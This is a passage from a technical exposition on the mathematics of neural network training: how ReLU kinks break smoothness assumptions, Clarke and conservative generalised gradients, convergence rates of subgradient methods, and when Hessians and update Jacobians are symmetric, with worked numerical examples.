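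The size of the jump also depends on the error. If the target y were 0, the loss would be half the squared ReLU of s, which has a Lipschitz gradient, so Katende's proof requires y ≠ 0. In a larger network, the gradient for a unit's incoming weights is the product of the values entering the unit, the unit's slope, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's output. Only the slope jumps when the unit crosses its kink, so the jump in the gradient is small if the network already fits the example well. Katende's claim that every crossing in a deeper network changes the gradient by a fixed amount is therefore too strong, but a single boundary point with a non-zero error is enough to rule out a global Lipschitz constant for the gradient.

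### Finite steps cross boundaries

As noted earlier, a step can cross an activation boundary without landing on it, so the gradient condition can fail even though the boundaries have measure zero. *Global convergence of the subgradient method for robust signal recovery* (2026) rules out only landing on a boundary. It proves that, for all but finitely many step sizes, the iterates from almost every starting point avoid any given set of measure zero, if the loss is locally Lipschitz and can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities.

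Crossing a boundary is enough to break the descent lemma. Suppose one ReLU unit receives w, another receives −w, and the network adds their outputs. The network then outputs |w|. With a target of −1, the loss is ½(|w| + 1)². Its second derivative is 1 everywhere except at w = 0, where the first derivative jumps from −1 to 1. If a bound almost everywhere were enough, the descent lemma with L = 1 would guarantee a falling loss for every step size below 2. With η = 0.2, gradient descent does this instead:

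| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.050 | −0.160 | 0.072 | −0.142 | alternates between ±0.111 |
| Loss | 0.551 | 0.673 | 0.575 | 0.653 | 0.617 |

The minimum loss is 0.5, at w = 0. The loss still rises on the first step and never settles at the minimum, which no step in the table reaches. A smaller step size narrows the oscillation but doesn't end it. The derivative's magnitude also stays at least 1 however close w gets to 0, so a small gradient no longer works as a test for convergence.

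Katende calls boundary crossings unavoidable in typical training but does not measure how often they happen. An experiment by Bertoin and colleagues gives indirect evidence. They trained a network with 2,000 ReLU units in its first hidden layer on batches of 128 MNIST images of handwritten digits. Each batch produced 256,000 inputs to first-layer units, and the smallest absolute value among them was typically between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. Because some unit is usually this close to its kink, even a small update can push it across. Crossings are therefore probably routine, although the experiment doesn't show how much each one changes the gradient of the average loss.

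### Landing exactly on a kink

On a computer, training can also land exactly on a boundary, where libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow use 0 as the slope of the ReLU. In exact arithmetic, with random initial weights and a random step size, this choice would have no effect with probability one.

Bertoin and colleagues tested this by training two copies of the network from the same initial weights on the same batches. One copy used 0 as the slope at the kink and the other used 1. Their weights stayed identical until step 65, when the input to one unit was exactly 0 and the copies diverged. The difference disappeared when they used 64-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones.

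They then drew 1,000 random weight settings for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units. For each setting, they checked whether the choice of slope changed the gradient on any MNIST image. It did for all of the settings with 16-bit numbers, 40% with 32-bit numbers and none with 64-bit numbers. In full training runs at 32 bits, test accuracy fell as the slope moved away from 0. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using the averages of a batch, greatly reduced the effect.

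A theorem by Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, seems to predict a much smaller figure than the measured 40%. It covers all parameter settings that a computer can represent for a network in which every unit has its own bias. For a given input, the share of settings at which the network isn't differentiable is at most the number of kinks divided by the number of representable values. For 768 ReLU units and 32-bit numbers, this limit is about 2 in 10 million, or roughly 1% across 60,000 images. The measured figure is probably higher because the theorem assumes exact calculations on rounded parameters, whereas a real computer also rounds every intermediate result. Bertoin and colleagues also drew their weights from a narrow range around zero, not evenly from all representable numbers.

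In networks without biases, the set of weights that puts a unit exactly at its kink can even have positive volume. Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, sampled random weights for such networks and found that some architectures often evaluate the ReLU at exactly 0. This happens when every unit in a layer is off, because the next layer then receives only zeros. If each layer has p units and weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, a given layer switches off completely with probability 2⁻ᵖ. In a network with ten layers of four units, this puts a later unit exactly at its kink about 44% of the time. The network's output is constant near such weights, so its gradient exists and is zero. But the ordinary chain rule cannot derive that gradient, because the ReLU has no derivative at 0.

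### Replacing the ReLU with a smooth curve

Another reply is to prove the theorem for a smooth approximation and then let the approximation approach the ReLU. Softplus with steepness k,

log(1 + e^(ku))/k,

is a natural choice. It differs from the ReLU by at most (log 2)/k, with the largest gap at u = 0. Its second derivative peaks at k/4 and its third derivative at about 0.096k².

| Steepness k | Largest gap from ReLU | Largest second derivative | Largest third derivative |
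|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.096 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 25 | 962 |
| 1,000 | 0.00069 | 250 | 96,225 |

Making the gap ten times smaller makes the second derivative ten times larger and the third derivative a hundred times larger. The slope rises from near 0 to near 1 over a width of about 1/k, so it rises faster as k grows.

Other smooth approximations have the same problem. Katende considers any family of twice continuously differentiable activations that converges to the ReLU and has slopes of at most 1. In the one-neuron example, the Lipschitz constant of the gradient must grow without bound as these activations approach the ReLU. With softplus, the most negative curvature on the line w + b = 0 is about 0.85 − k/2, or about −499 at k = 1,000. At that k, the descent lemma covers only step sizes below about 0.004, and this limit shrinks to zero as k grows.

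A theorem about softplus with a fixed k still holds for a softplus network. Some theorems about escaping saddle points depend on this, as a later section explains, but their constants do not apply to the ReLU.

Katende proposes a different condition, which bounds how much one gradient step can stretch the distance between two nearby parameter settings. If every step shrinks distances by a fixed factor, two training runs that start close together converge towards each other. However, the condition requires the runs to stay away from activation boundaries, so it doesn't cover runs that cross one. It also fails on the active side of the one-neuron example, where raising w and lowering b by the same amount leaves s unchanged. Two runs that differ only in this way never get closer.

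### The Clarke subdifferential

When a gradient does not exist at a point, a proof can use the gradients at nearby points. The Clarke subdifferential of a locally Lipschitz loss f at θ, written ∂f(θ), consists of all limits of gradients ∇f(θₙ) as points θₙ where f is differentiable approach θ, together with all weighted averages of these limits. Where f is continuously differentiable, the set contains only the gradient.

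The ReLU has slopes 0 and 1 on either side of 0, so its Clarke subdifferential there is the interval [0, 1]. The Clarke subdifferential of ½(|w| + 1)² at w = 0 is [−1, 1]. This interval contains 0, so w = 0 is a Clarke critical point, which takes the place of a point with zero gradient. Every local minimum is a Clarke critical point.

Having zero in the Clarke subdifferential is a much weaker condition than having zero gradient on a smooth function. On the boundary of the one-neuron example, the Clarke subdifferential is the segment from (0, 0) to (−1, −1), which contains zero, so every boundary point is critical. Yet raising w and b by equal amounts from any of these points lowers the loss at an initial rate of √2 per unit of distance. On a smooth loss, the rate of descent from a point with zero gradient is zero in every direction.

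### What backpropagation returns at a kink

Backpropagation computes the gradient of a network by combining the derivatives of its individual operations. Its result at a kink can lie outside the Clarke subdifferential. An example from Lee and colleagues is

ReLU(u) − ½ReLU(−u).

This function has slope ½ to the left of 0 and slope 1 to the right, so its Clarke subdifferential at 0 is [½, 1]. Backpropagation uses a slope of 0 for each ReLU at 0, so it returns 0.

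The error can occur even where the function has no kink. ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) equals u, so its derivative is 1 everywhere, but backpropagation returns 0 at u = 0. Gradient descent started at u = 0 would therefore not move, even though it is not a stationary point of the function.

Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, call such a point an artificial critical point. They also coded the ReLU in three equivalent ways: directly, as ReLU(−u) + u, and as the average of the two. At u = 0, TensorFlow returned derivatives of 0, 1 and ½ respectively. The result depends on the program as well as the function, so no generalised derivative defined from the function alone can usefully describe it.

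Biases remove the problem in many networks. Lee and colleagues prove that if every unit has its own bias, backpropagation returns the true gradient wherever one exists and an element of the Clarke subdifferential elsewhere. Convolutional layers usually do not meet this condition because many of their outputs share one bias.

### Why conservative fields fit backpropagation

For networks in general, Bolte and Pauwels replace the Clarke subdifferential with a conservative field. This is a rule D that assigns a closed, bounded, non-empty set of vectors to each parameter setting, in such a way that limits of its vectors stay in the field. It must also obey the chain rule along every absolutely continuous curve θ(t), a class that includes all ordinary paths with finite speed:

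d/dt f(θ(t)) = v · θ′(t) for every v in D(θ(t)), at almost every time t.

The definition allows the wrong derivatives above because its equation only has to hold at "almost every time". Suppose f(u) = u and D(0) contains both 1 and the incorrect value 0. A curve that passes through u = 0 at non-zero speed is there only for an instant, and the equation may fail at single instants. A curve that stays at 0 has zero speed, so v · θ′(t) is zero for every v in D(0), which matches the rate of change of f along the curve.

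With more parameters, a curve can run along a boundary at non-zero speed. All vectors in D must then give the same rate of change of the loss along the boundary, but they can differ in the perpendicular direction. *The structure of conservative gradient fields* (Lewis and Tian, 2021) proves that when polynomial equations and inequalities describe both the loss and D, every vector in D is a Clarke subgradient plus a vector perpendicular to one of the smooth pieces into which the parameter space divides.

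The usual rules for sums and compositions also hold for conservative fields, although they can fail for Clarke subdifferentials. For ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) at u = 0, adding the Clarke subdifferentials of the two terms gives [0, 2], but the Clarke subdifferential of the whole expression contains only 1. The larger set is still a valid conservative field. Because each operation in a network has a conservative field, Bolte and Pauwels combine these fields by the chain rule and conclude that backpropagation returns elements of a conservative field for the loss. For networks made from standard operations, the output of backpropagation equals the ordinary gradient except on finitely many smooth surfaces of lower dimension.

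Averaging the gradients that backpropagation returns along a straight segment, then taking the dot product with the displacement, therefore gives the exact change in the loss, even if the segment crosses kinks. The corresponding calculation for the change in the gradient is wrong when the segment crosses kinks, because automatic differentiation leaves out the curvature there.

### Convergence without smoothness

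The stochastic subgradient method works like gradient descent but replaces the gradient with a noisy estimate of an element of the Clarke subdifferential. *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2018) proves that the method converges in a limited sense for most losses used in deep learning.

Their main condition is that the graph of the loss divides into finitely many smooth pieces that fit together regularly. Semialgebraic functions, which can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, meet this condition. The squared-error loss of a ReLU network is semialgebraic. Larger families of "tame" functions also allow exponentials and logarithms, so they include softplus and cross-entropy. *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) relies on the same idea for constrained training of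 networks built from ReLU, GELU and Mish, another smooth activation. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) is an introduction to tame functions.

The theorem also assumes that the parameters stay bounded and that the noise averages to zero without growing too fast. The step sizes must shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, as with 1/k at step k. Then, with probability one, the loss converges and every limit point of the parameters is Clarke critical.

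The proof compares training with a continuous path that always moves against some Clarke subgradient. The iterates follow such paths more closely as the step sizes shrink. By the chain rule, the loss along each path falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the shortest vector in the Clarke subdifferential, so it keeps falling until that set contains zero. For tame functions, the set of critical loss values also has measure zero, which prevents the iterates from drifting forever between critical points with different losses.

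Some restriction of this kind is necessary. Davis and colleagues cite a function of one variable with Lipschitz constant 1 whose Clarke subdifferential is the unit interval at every point. Every point is therefore critical, so convergence to a critical point would be meaningless.

Bolte and Pauwels prove a similar result for training as libraries do it, with mini-batches and backpropagation. The step sizes must shrink faster than 1/log k. Limit points are then critical for the conservative field. Some of them could be artificial critical points, but Bolte and Pauwels prove in their other 2020 paper that training from a random start avoids these with probability one.

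Even a genuine critical point can be a bad place for training to stop. In the one-neuron example, one gradient step from s = 3 with η = 0.8 moves s to −0.2, where the neuron is off and the gradient is zero. Training ends there with a loss of 0.5, although the minimum is 0. This is consistent with the convergence theorem, because every point with s < 0 is critical.

Noise can help training leave some bad critical points, but the kind of noise matters. *Stochastic Subgradient Descent at Sharply Repulsive Points* (2026) proves that training with Gaussian noise avoids points the paper calls sharply repulsive, and gives a counterexample for bounded noise.

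Other extensions give the same guarantee for different algorithms. Ding and Toh (2024), in *Stochastic Bregman Subgradient Methods for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization Problems*, prove convergence for methods that measure step length with something other than ordinary distance, including one with momentum. *Decentralized Stochastic Subgradient-type Methods with Communication Compression for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) covers training across several machines that exchange compressed messages.

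Bolte and Pauwels also conjectured that the parameters themselves converge instead of circling among several limit points. Lai and Song recently proved this for the subgradient method without noise, with step sizes 1/k and bounded parameters, according to Chzhen and Schechtman (2026), who give a second proof in *On convergence rates of subgradient descent on semialgebraic functions*.

### How fast it converges

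The theorems above describe what happens after infinitely many steps, and set no limit on how long training takes to get near a critical point. An L-smooth loss has such a limit. With η = 1/L, the descent lemma implies that at least one of the first K gradients has squared length at most

2L(f(θ₀) − f_min)/K,

where θ₀ is the starting point and f_min is a lower bound on the loss. Ten times as many steps make the bound ten times smaller.

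Davis and colleagues list the rates known in 2018 for stochastic methods. For convex losses, the gap to the minimum shrinks like K^(−1/2), and for smooth losses, the gradient's length shrinks like K^(−1/4). Weakly convex losses, which can be made convex by adding a large enough multiple of ‖θ‖², have a similar K^(−1/4) rate. This class includes losses with upward kinks, such as ½(|w| + 1)². But it excludes the one-neuron loss, whose slope drops from 0 to −1 as s increases through 0, because adding a smooth quadratic can't remove a sudden drop in slope.

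Chzhen and Schechtman proved the first rates for semialgebraic functions in April 2026. They divide the parameter space into smooth pieces and match each iterate with a piece close to it. Near a piece, the iterates roughly follow gradient descent on the loss restricted to that piece. The proof adds up the resulting decreases, together with the errors from switching between pieces. For a suitable small, constant step size, the average squared gradient along the nearby pieces is at most a constant times

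K^(−2/(3R + 8)),

where R is one less than the number of different dimensions among the pieces. The one-neuron loss has two half-planes and a line, so R = 1.

| Case | Extra steps needed for a bound ten times smaller |
|---|---|
| L-smooth loss | 10 times as many |
| R = 1 | about 316,000 times as many |
| R = 2 | 10 million times as many |
| R = 10 | 10¹⁹ times as many |

In the worst case, R equals the number of parameters, and the bound is useless for a large network. The bound could be much better if the loss divides into pieces of only a few different dimensions, or if training passes through only a few kinds of piece. The paper suggests, but does not prove, that the second possibility could sharpen the theorem. The theorem also covers only training without mini-batch noise in which the parameters stay in a bounded region chosen in advance.

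It also uses a weak measure of progress. Near the boundary in the one-neuron example, the matching piece can be the line w + b = 0. The loss is constant along that line, so a point beside it counts as almost stationary even if the loss falls steeply to one side.

Algorithms designed around a different measure, Goldstein stationarity, have better convergence rates. A point passes this test if some weighted average of the gradients within a distance δ of it is short. For ½(|w| + 1)², points near w = 0 pass because the gradients on the two sides cancel. Chzhen and Schechtman note that the test can be misleading, because for any δ there is a function that passes the test at the origin even though no point within δ of the origin has a short subgradient.

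## When the Hessian is symmetric

The Hessian of a loss is symmetric if differentiating first in θᵢ and then in θⱼ gives the same number as differentiating in the reverse order. This holds for ordinary networks at almost every parameter setting, even if the network's activations have kinks. Asymmetry is much more common in the Jacobians of update rules, because many training methods do not follow the gradient of any single function.

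### Schwarz's theorem

By Schwarz's theorem, if a function's second partial derivatives exist near a point and are continuous there, its mixed second derivatives at that point do not depend on the order of differentiation. Mathematicians published incomplete proofs for more than a century before Hermann Schwarz gave a rigorous one in 1873.

For a function of two variables, both mixed derivatives come from the same quantity:

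D(h, k) = f(x + h, y + k) − f(x + h, y) − f(x, y + k) + f(x, y).

Dividing f(x+h, y+k) − f(x+h, y) − f(x, y+k) + f(x, y) by hk and letting h go to 0 before k gives the derivative of f first in x and then in y. Letting k go to 0 first gives the other order. If the second derivatives are continuous, the two limits are equal.

The Hessian is also symmetric under a weaker condition, that the gradient is differentiable at the point. This means there is a single matrix M such that, for small steps δ in any direction, ∇f(θ + δ) equals ∇f(θ) + Mδ up to an error that shrinks faster than ‖δ‖. The second partial derivatives can exist even when the gradient is not differentiable, because they describe only how the gradient changes along the coordinate axes.

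The classical counterexample is

f(x, y) = xy(x² − y²)/(x² + y²), with f(0, 0) = 0.

On the y-axis, the slope of f in the x direction is the limit of f(h, y)/h = y(h² − y²)/(h² + y²) as h goes to 0, which is −y. Differentiating −y with respect to y gives a mixed derivative of −1 at the origin. On the x-axis, the slope in the y direction is the limit of f(x, k)/k = x(x² − k²)/(x² + k²) as k goes to 0, which is x. Differentiating x with respect to x gives 1 for the other mixed derivative at the origin.

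The gradient of this function is continuous everywhere but not differentiable at the origin. The gradient is (0, t) at the point (t, 0) and (−t, 0) at (0, t). A linear map with these values would equal (−t, t) at (t, t), but the gradient there is (t, −t).

The function is also L-smooth, because its second derivatives stay below a fixed bound at every other point. An L-smooth loss can therefore have an asymmetric Hessian, but only on a set of zero volume, because a Lipschitz gradient is differentiable almost everywhere by Rademacher's theorem.

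### Smooth and ReLU networks

With a smooth activation such as tanh, GELU or softplus, and a smooth error function, the loss has continuous derivatives of every order. By Schwarz's theorem, the Hessian is therefore symmetric at every parameter setting. This holds even for losses, such as L(a, b), whose second derivatives are unbounded.

A ReLU network's loss is smooth between activation boundaries, so its Hessian is symmetric there. On a boundary, the Hessian usually doesn't exist. In the one-neuron example from the previous section, even the first derivative in w doesn't exist at w + b = 0, so the mixed derivatives don't exist there either.

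Another approach keeps the kinks' contribution to the Hessian by treating derivatives as generalised functions, which can include infinitely thin spikes. Mixed derivatives defined this way are always the same regardless of the order of differentiation. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) uses generalised functions to study the expected loss of ReLU networks, whose Hessians can contain such spikes.

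### Asymmetry from piecewise-linear parts

A network built from ReLUs can still have a point where both mixed derivatives exist and differ. The following example is constructed for illustration and does not come from a trained network. Let

f(x, y) = x · c(x, y),

where c(x, y) is y clipped to the interval from −|x| to |x|. If |y| is less than |x|, then f = xy. If y is larger than |x|, then f = x|x|, and if y is less than −|x|, then f = −x|x|.

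Since f(0, y) = 0, the derivative of f in x on the y-axis is the limit of f(h, y)/h = c(h, y) as h goes to 0. The clipping keeps c(h, y) between −|h| and |h|, so this limit is 0 for every y. Differentiating f first in x and then in y therefore gives 0 on the y-axis.

On the x-axis, the derivative of f with respect to y is x. For any x other than 0, small values of y fall inside the clipping interval, so f = xy near y = 0 and the derivative there is x. At x = 0, f is 0 for every y, so the derivative is 0, which also equals x. Differentiating x with respect to x gives 1 at the origin, while the other order of differentiation gives 0.

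A ReLU network with input 1 can compute this function. Its first layer produces |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its second layer uses y as a bias to compute

½(| |x| + y | − | |x| − y |),

which equals the clipped y, with each absolute value again made from two ReLUs. The output layer multiplies the result by x. The network thus has tied weights, since x appears in both the first and last layers. With a squared-error loss and a target of −1, the loss is ½(f + 1)². Because f is 0 on both axes, this loss has the same mixed derivatives at the origin, 0 and 1.

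Without the tying, the two copies of x would be separate weights, and all the second partial derivatives of the network's output would exist at the origin and equal 0.

Training software would not detect the asymmetry. It computes the regular Hessian, which holds each unit's on or off state fixed and is therefore the Hessian of a smooth function. If the software sets the slope at each kink to 0, it returns the zero matrix at the origin in this example.

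### Updates that are not gradients

Many methods change the parameters by −ηU(θ), where U is an update direction. The Jacobian J of U has entries ∂Uᵢ/∂θⱼ. If U is the gradient of a loss, J is the Hessian of that loss, so it is symmetric wherever Schwarz's theorem applies.

Conversely, if U is continuously differentiable and J is symmetric everywhere on a simply connected region (one where every closed loop can shrink to a point without leaving the region), then U is the gradient of some function there. This can fail if the region is not simply connected. For example, the field (−y, x)/(x² + y²) has a symmetric Jacobian everywhere except the origin, where it is undefined, but its integral around a circle centered on the origin is nonzero. The integral of a gradient around any closed loop is 0, because it equals the net change in a function that returns to its starting value.

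If a continuously differentiable update has an asymmetric Jacobian at even one point, no loss function has that update as its gradient. *Curl Descent* (2025) applies this test to Hebbian rules, which strengthen connections between units that are active together, and anti-Hebbian rules, which weaken them. Networks that mix both kinds of rule generally do not follow a gradient. With symmetric weights, a network follows a gradient only if it is purely Hebbian or purely anti-Hebbian.

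#### Two players with opposite losses

*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) discusses a game in which one player controls x and tries to lower xy, while the other controls y and tries to lower −xy. If each player uses the gradient of its own loss, the joint update direction is U = (y, −x). The Jacobian of U has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and its eigenvalues are i and −i.

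With infinitely small steps, the players circle the origin forever and x² + y² stays constant. With finite steps, each update multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², so the players spiral outwards at any step size. At η = 0.1, their distance from the origin doubles about every 139 steps. Generative adversarial networks have the same structure, since one network produces images while another tries to distinguish them from real ones.

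Letcher and colleagues split the Jacobian of any game into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign when transposed. A game with only the symmetric part is equivalent to descending a single function, while one with only the antisymmetric part conserves a quantity, which in this game is x² + y². Their method corrects the update by adding the transposed antisymmetric part times U. Here the added term is (x, y), which moves both players towards the origin. With a correction weight of 1 and η = 0.1, each step reduces x² + y² by 18%.

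Not every asymmetric Jacobian causes rotation. For a 2 × 2 Jacobian with rows (p, q) and (r, s), a condition in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020) says that the eigenvalues are real exactly when

(q − r)² ≤ (p − s)² + (q + r)².

The left side measures the antisymmetric part. The right side is zero only when the symmetric part is a multiple of the identity matrix, and then even a tiny antisymmetric part produces complex eigenvalues.

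#### Temporal-difference learning and stop-gradients

Temporal-difference learning trains a model to predict the total future reward from each state, with a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, it shifts the prediction V(s) towards r + γV(s′), but it does not adjust V(s′) to reduce the difference between the two.

Suppose a process has three states in a ring and at each step either stays put or moves to the next state, with equal probability. Each state has its own prediction V(s), and γ = 0.9. The process spends a third of its time in state 1 and moves from there to state 2 half the time, so raising V(2) by 1 changes the average update of V(1) by 1/3 × 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.15. Raising V(1) has no effect on the update of V(2), because state 2 never leads directly to state 1. The Jacobian is therefore asymmetric, and two of its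 eigenvalues are complex. It would be symmetric if moves between each pair of states were equally frequent in both directions.

*Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) explains why temporal-difference learning still converges when the predictions are linear in the parameters. Near the solution θ*, the average update direction is B(θ − θ*), where B may be asymmetric. B is the sum of a symmetric matrix A and an antisymmetric matrix. For any displacement v = θ − θ*, the antisymmetric part contributes nothing to vᵀBv, so the update has the same component towards the solution as Av, which is half the gradient of vᵀAv. Convergence proofs for gradient descent therefore apply almost unchanged. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks in general, because temporal-difference learning can diverge when the predictions are nonlinear in the parameters.

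*Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) describes the method as a gradient step on a squared error whose target uses a frozen copy of the parameters. The method refreshes this copy after each step. In code, applying a "stop-gradient" instruction to the target has the same effect, because the software then treats the target as constant when differentiating.

For example, putting a stop-gradient on b in the loss ½(a − b)² makes the update direction (a − b, 0). Its Jacobian has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0), so it is not symmetric. Without the stop-gradient, the second row would be (−1, 1) and the matrix would be symmetric. Each step still follows the gradient of a loss with b held constant, but that loss changes whenever b does. In a larger model where other terms also train b, the loss therefore may not fall, even with very small steps.

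#### Policy gradients

Policy gradient methods train an agent by making actions that led to high reward more likely. The gradient of the discounted reward includes a factor γᵗ for an action at time t, but many implementations omit it. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) shows that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function.

In their example, an agent earns a reward of 1 if it makes the right choice twice in a row. The probabilities of these choices are σ(θ₁) and σ(θ₂), where σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Leaving out the factor gives the update

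(γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂), σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)).

The two cross derivatives differ by (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which is positive everywhere when γ is less than 1. At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 and γ = 0.9, the difference is 0.00625.

Nota and Thomas also construct a task on which this update drives the agent towards the worst possible policy, whether or not the rewards are discounted. The task has only one parameter, so the update is the derivative of a function, in this case twice the probability of the bad action. A symmetric Jacobian therefore guarantees only that the update is the gradient of some function, which may not be a useful one to maximise. Nota and Thomas reviewed the papers behind eight popular algorithms and found that only one acknowledged leaving out the factor.

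#### Straight-through estimators

Quantisation rounds the weights, and rounding has zero derivative almost everywhere, so ordinary backpropagation gives no useful update. A straight-through estimator rounds the weights when it computes the loss but treats the derivative of rounding as 1 during backpropagation.

Apply this to the two-weight loss L(a, b), with both weights rounded to whole numbers A and B. The update direction is

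(B(AB − 1), A(AB − 1)).

The update is constant between rounding thresholds, so its Jacobian is zero, and therefore symmetric, almost everywhere. Yet it isn't a gradient, because its line integral anticlockwise around the rectangle with opposite corners (1.6, 0.1) and (2.4, 0.9), where A is always 2, is −0.8 instead of 0. The bottom side contributes 0 because B is 0 there. The top side contributes −0.8 because B is 1, the first component of the update is 1 and the path runs to the left. The vertical sides cancel. So no locally Lipschitz function has this update as its gradient, even almost everywhere. The Jacobian test fails here because the update jumps at the thresholds.

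Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, prove that for networks with rounded activations, such an update still points, on average, in a direction that lowers the expected loss if the estimator is well chosen. A poor choice made training unstable near some local minima, which they confirmed on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. More elaborate estimators may not help much. Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024), in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise*, prove that a large class of alternatives for rounded weights trains almost identically to the straight-through estimator once the initial weights and learning rate are adjusted, and that Adam needs no adjustment.

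### Preconditioned Hessians

Adam divides each parameter's step by a positive number. These numbers form a diagonal matrix P, called a preconditioner. If they stay fixed and we ignore momentum, the update direction is P⁻¹∇f and its Jacobian is P⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian.

At the minimum (1, 1) of the two-weight loss, every entry of H is 1. If P has diagonal entries 1 and 4, the matrices are as follows:

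| Matrix | First row | Second row | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 and 2 |
| P⁻¹H | 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0 and 1.25 |
| P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2) | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0 and 1.25 |

The second matrix is not symmetric, but it has the same real eigenvalues as the third, which is. This follows from the identity

P⁻¹H = P^(−1/2) (P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2)) P^(1/2),

which Bai and colleagues also use in their analysis of Adam. The outer factors are inverses of each other, so they amount to a change of coordinates and leave the eigenvalues unchanged. In the rescaled coordinates P^(1/2)θ, the method is ordinary gradient descent on the same loss.

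The eigenvectors do change. In the example, the eigenvectors of P⁻¹H are (4, 1) and (1, −1), which aren't perpendicular in the original coordinates but become perpendicular after the rescaling.

The largest eigenvalue of the symmetric version is the *preconditioned sharpness*. Without momentum, preconditioned gradient descent is unstable on a quadratic loss when the preconditioned sharpness exceeds 2/η. At (1, 1) in the example, the limit on the step size therefore rises from 1 to 1.6. With Adam's form of momentum, the limit on η times the preconditioned sharpness is 2(1 + β)/(1 − β). *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (Itin, 2026) gives this formula for gradient averaging. For β = 0.9, the limit is 38, which accounts for the Adam spikes described earlier.

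#### When the preconditioner moves

If P depends on the current parameters, the product rule adds a term to the Jacobian containing the derivatives of P⁻¹ multiplied by the gradient. For example, take the loss ½(x² + y²) and multiply the first component of its gradient by 1 + y². The update direction is then (x(1 + y²), y). Here P⁻¹H is diagonal and therefore symmetric, but the Jacobian has off-diagonal entries 2xy and 0. The extra term is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it doesn't affect stability at a critical point.

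Adam's preconditioner also depends on past gradients, so the same parameters can produce different updates at different times. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) points out that adaptive methods do not follow a linear rule, even on a quadratic loss. An eigenvalue condition therefore isn't guaranteed to describe their stability, though it works fairly well in practice. According to *Taming Curvature* (2026), η times the current preconditioned sharpness tends to hover around 38 during training with Adam. A likely reason the condition works is that Adam's standard setting averages squared gradients over roughly the last thousand steps, so P usually changes slowly. Itin also freezes P at one point in training, but calls this an approximation because the real P changes along the path and is correlated with the current batch.

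However P changes, the loss never increases in the limit of infinitely small steps without momentum, because its rate of change is −∇fᵀP⁻¹∇f ≤ 0. *Endogenous Regime Switching Driven by Scalar-Irreducible Learning Dynamics* (2026) makes this point for all positive semi-definite preconditioners, which never turn the update uphill. Unlike the two-player game, a preconditioned method can therefore have an asymmetric Jacobian and still descend the loss.

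### What proofs and algorithms take from symmetry

A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues and a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Near a minimum, gradient descent therefore splits into independent one-dimensional problems. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, each step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If every eigenvalue is positive and below 2/η, every step brings the parameters closer to the minimum.

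Without symmetry, safe eigenvalues don't guarantee this. Suppose the Jacobian has rows (1, 10) and (0, 1), so both eigenvalues are 1, and let η = 0.5. Starting from (0, 1), the distance from the solution changes like this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.00 | 5.02 | 5.01 | 3.75 | 2.50 | 0.10 |

The method converges, but the first step makes the distance five times larger. On a real loss, such a step could move the parameters outside the region where the quadratic approximation holds.

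Symmetry also makes large Hessians practical to study. The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has 10¹² entries, usually too many to store. But software can compute the product of the Hessian with any vector using about as much computation as a few gradient calculations. *Taming Curvature* uses these products in power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and rescales it until it lines up with the leading eigenvector. Power iteration would fail for the two-player game, where the vector (1, 0) becomes (0, −1), then (−1, 0), and keeps rotating.

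The Lanczos algorithm usually needs fewer Hessian-vector products than power iteration and can estimate several eigenvalues at once. It starts from a random vector and builds a set of perpendicular directions, multiplying the latest direction by the Hessian each time and removing the result's overlap with earlier ones. If the matrix is symmetric, the result can overlap only with the last two directions in exact arithmetic. The algorithm therefore needs to store only those two directions and a small matrix with nonzero entries on and next to its diagonal, whose eigenvalues approximate the extreme eigenvalues of the Hessian. If the matrix is asymmetric, the result can overlap with all the earlier directions, so Arnoldi iteration, the usual replacement, has to store them all. For Adam, the standard Lanczos algorithm should therefore use P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2) rather than P⁻¹H, which is asymmetric.

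Proofs about particular networks use the same facts. Arjevani studied a three-layer ReLU network trained to separate two groups of points. With the last layer's bias removed, the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian come in equal pairs. Restoring the bias splits two of the pairs, and the larger pair becomes two isolated eigenvalues far above the rest. The proof relies on Cauchy interlacing, a theorem that limits how far eigenvalues can shift when a symmetric matrix gains a row and column. (The "symmetry" in the title of that paper refers to something else: transformations of the parameters that leave the Hessian unchanged.)

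### A theory that assumes a symmetric Jacobian

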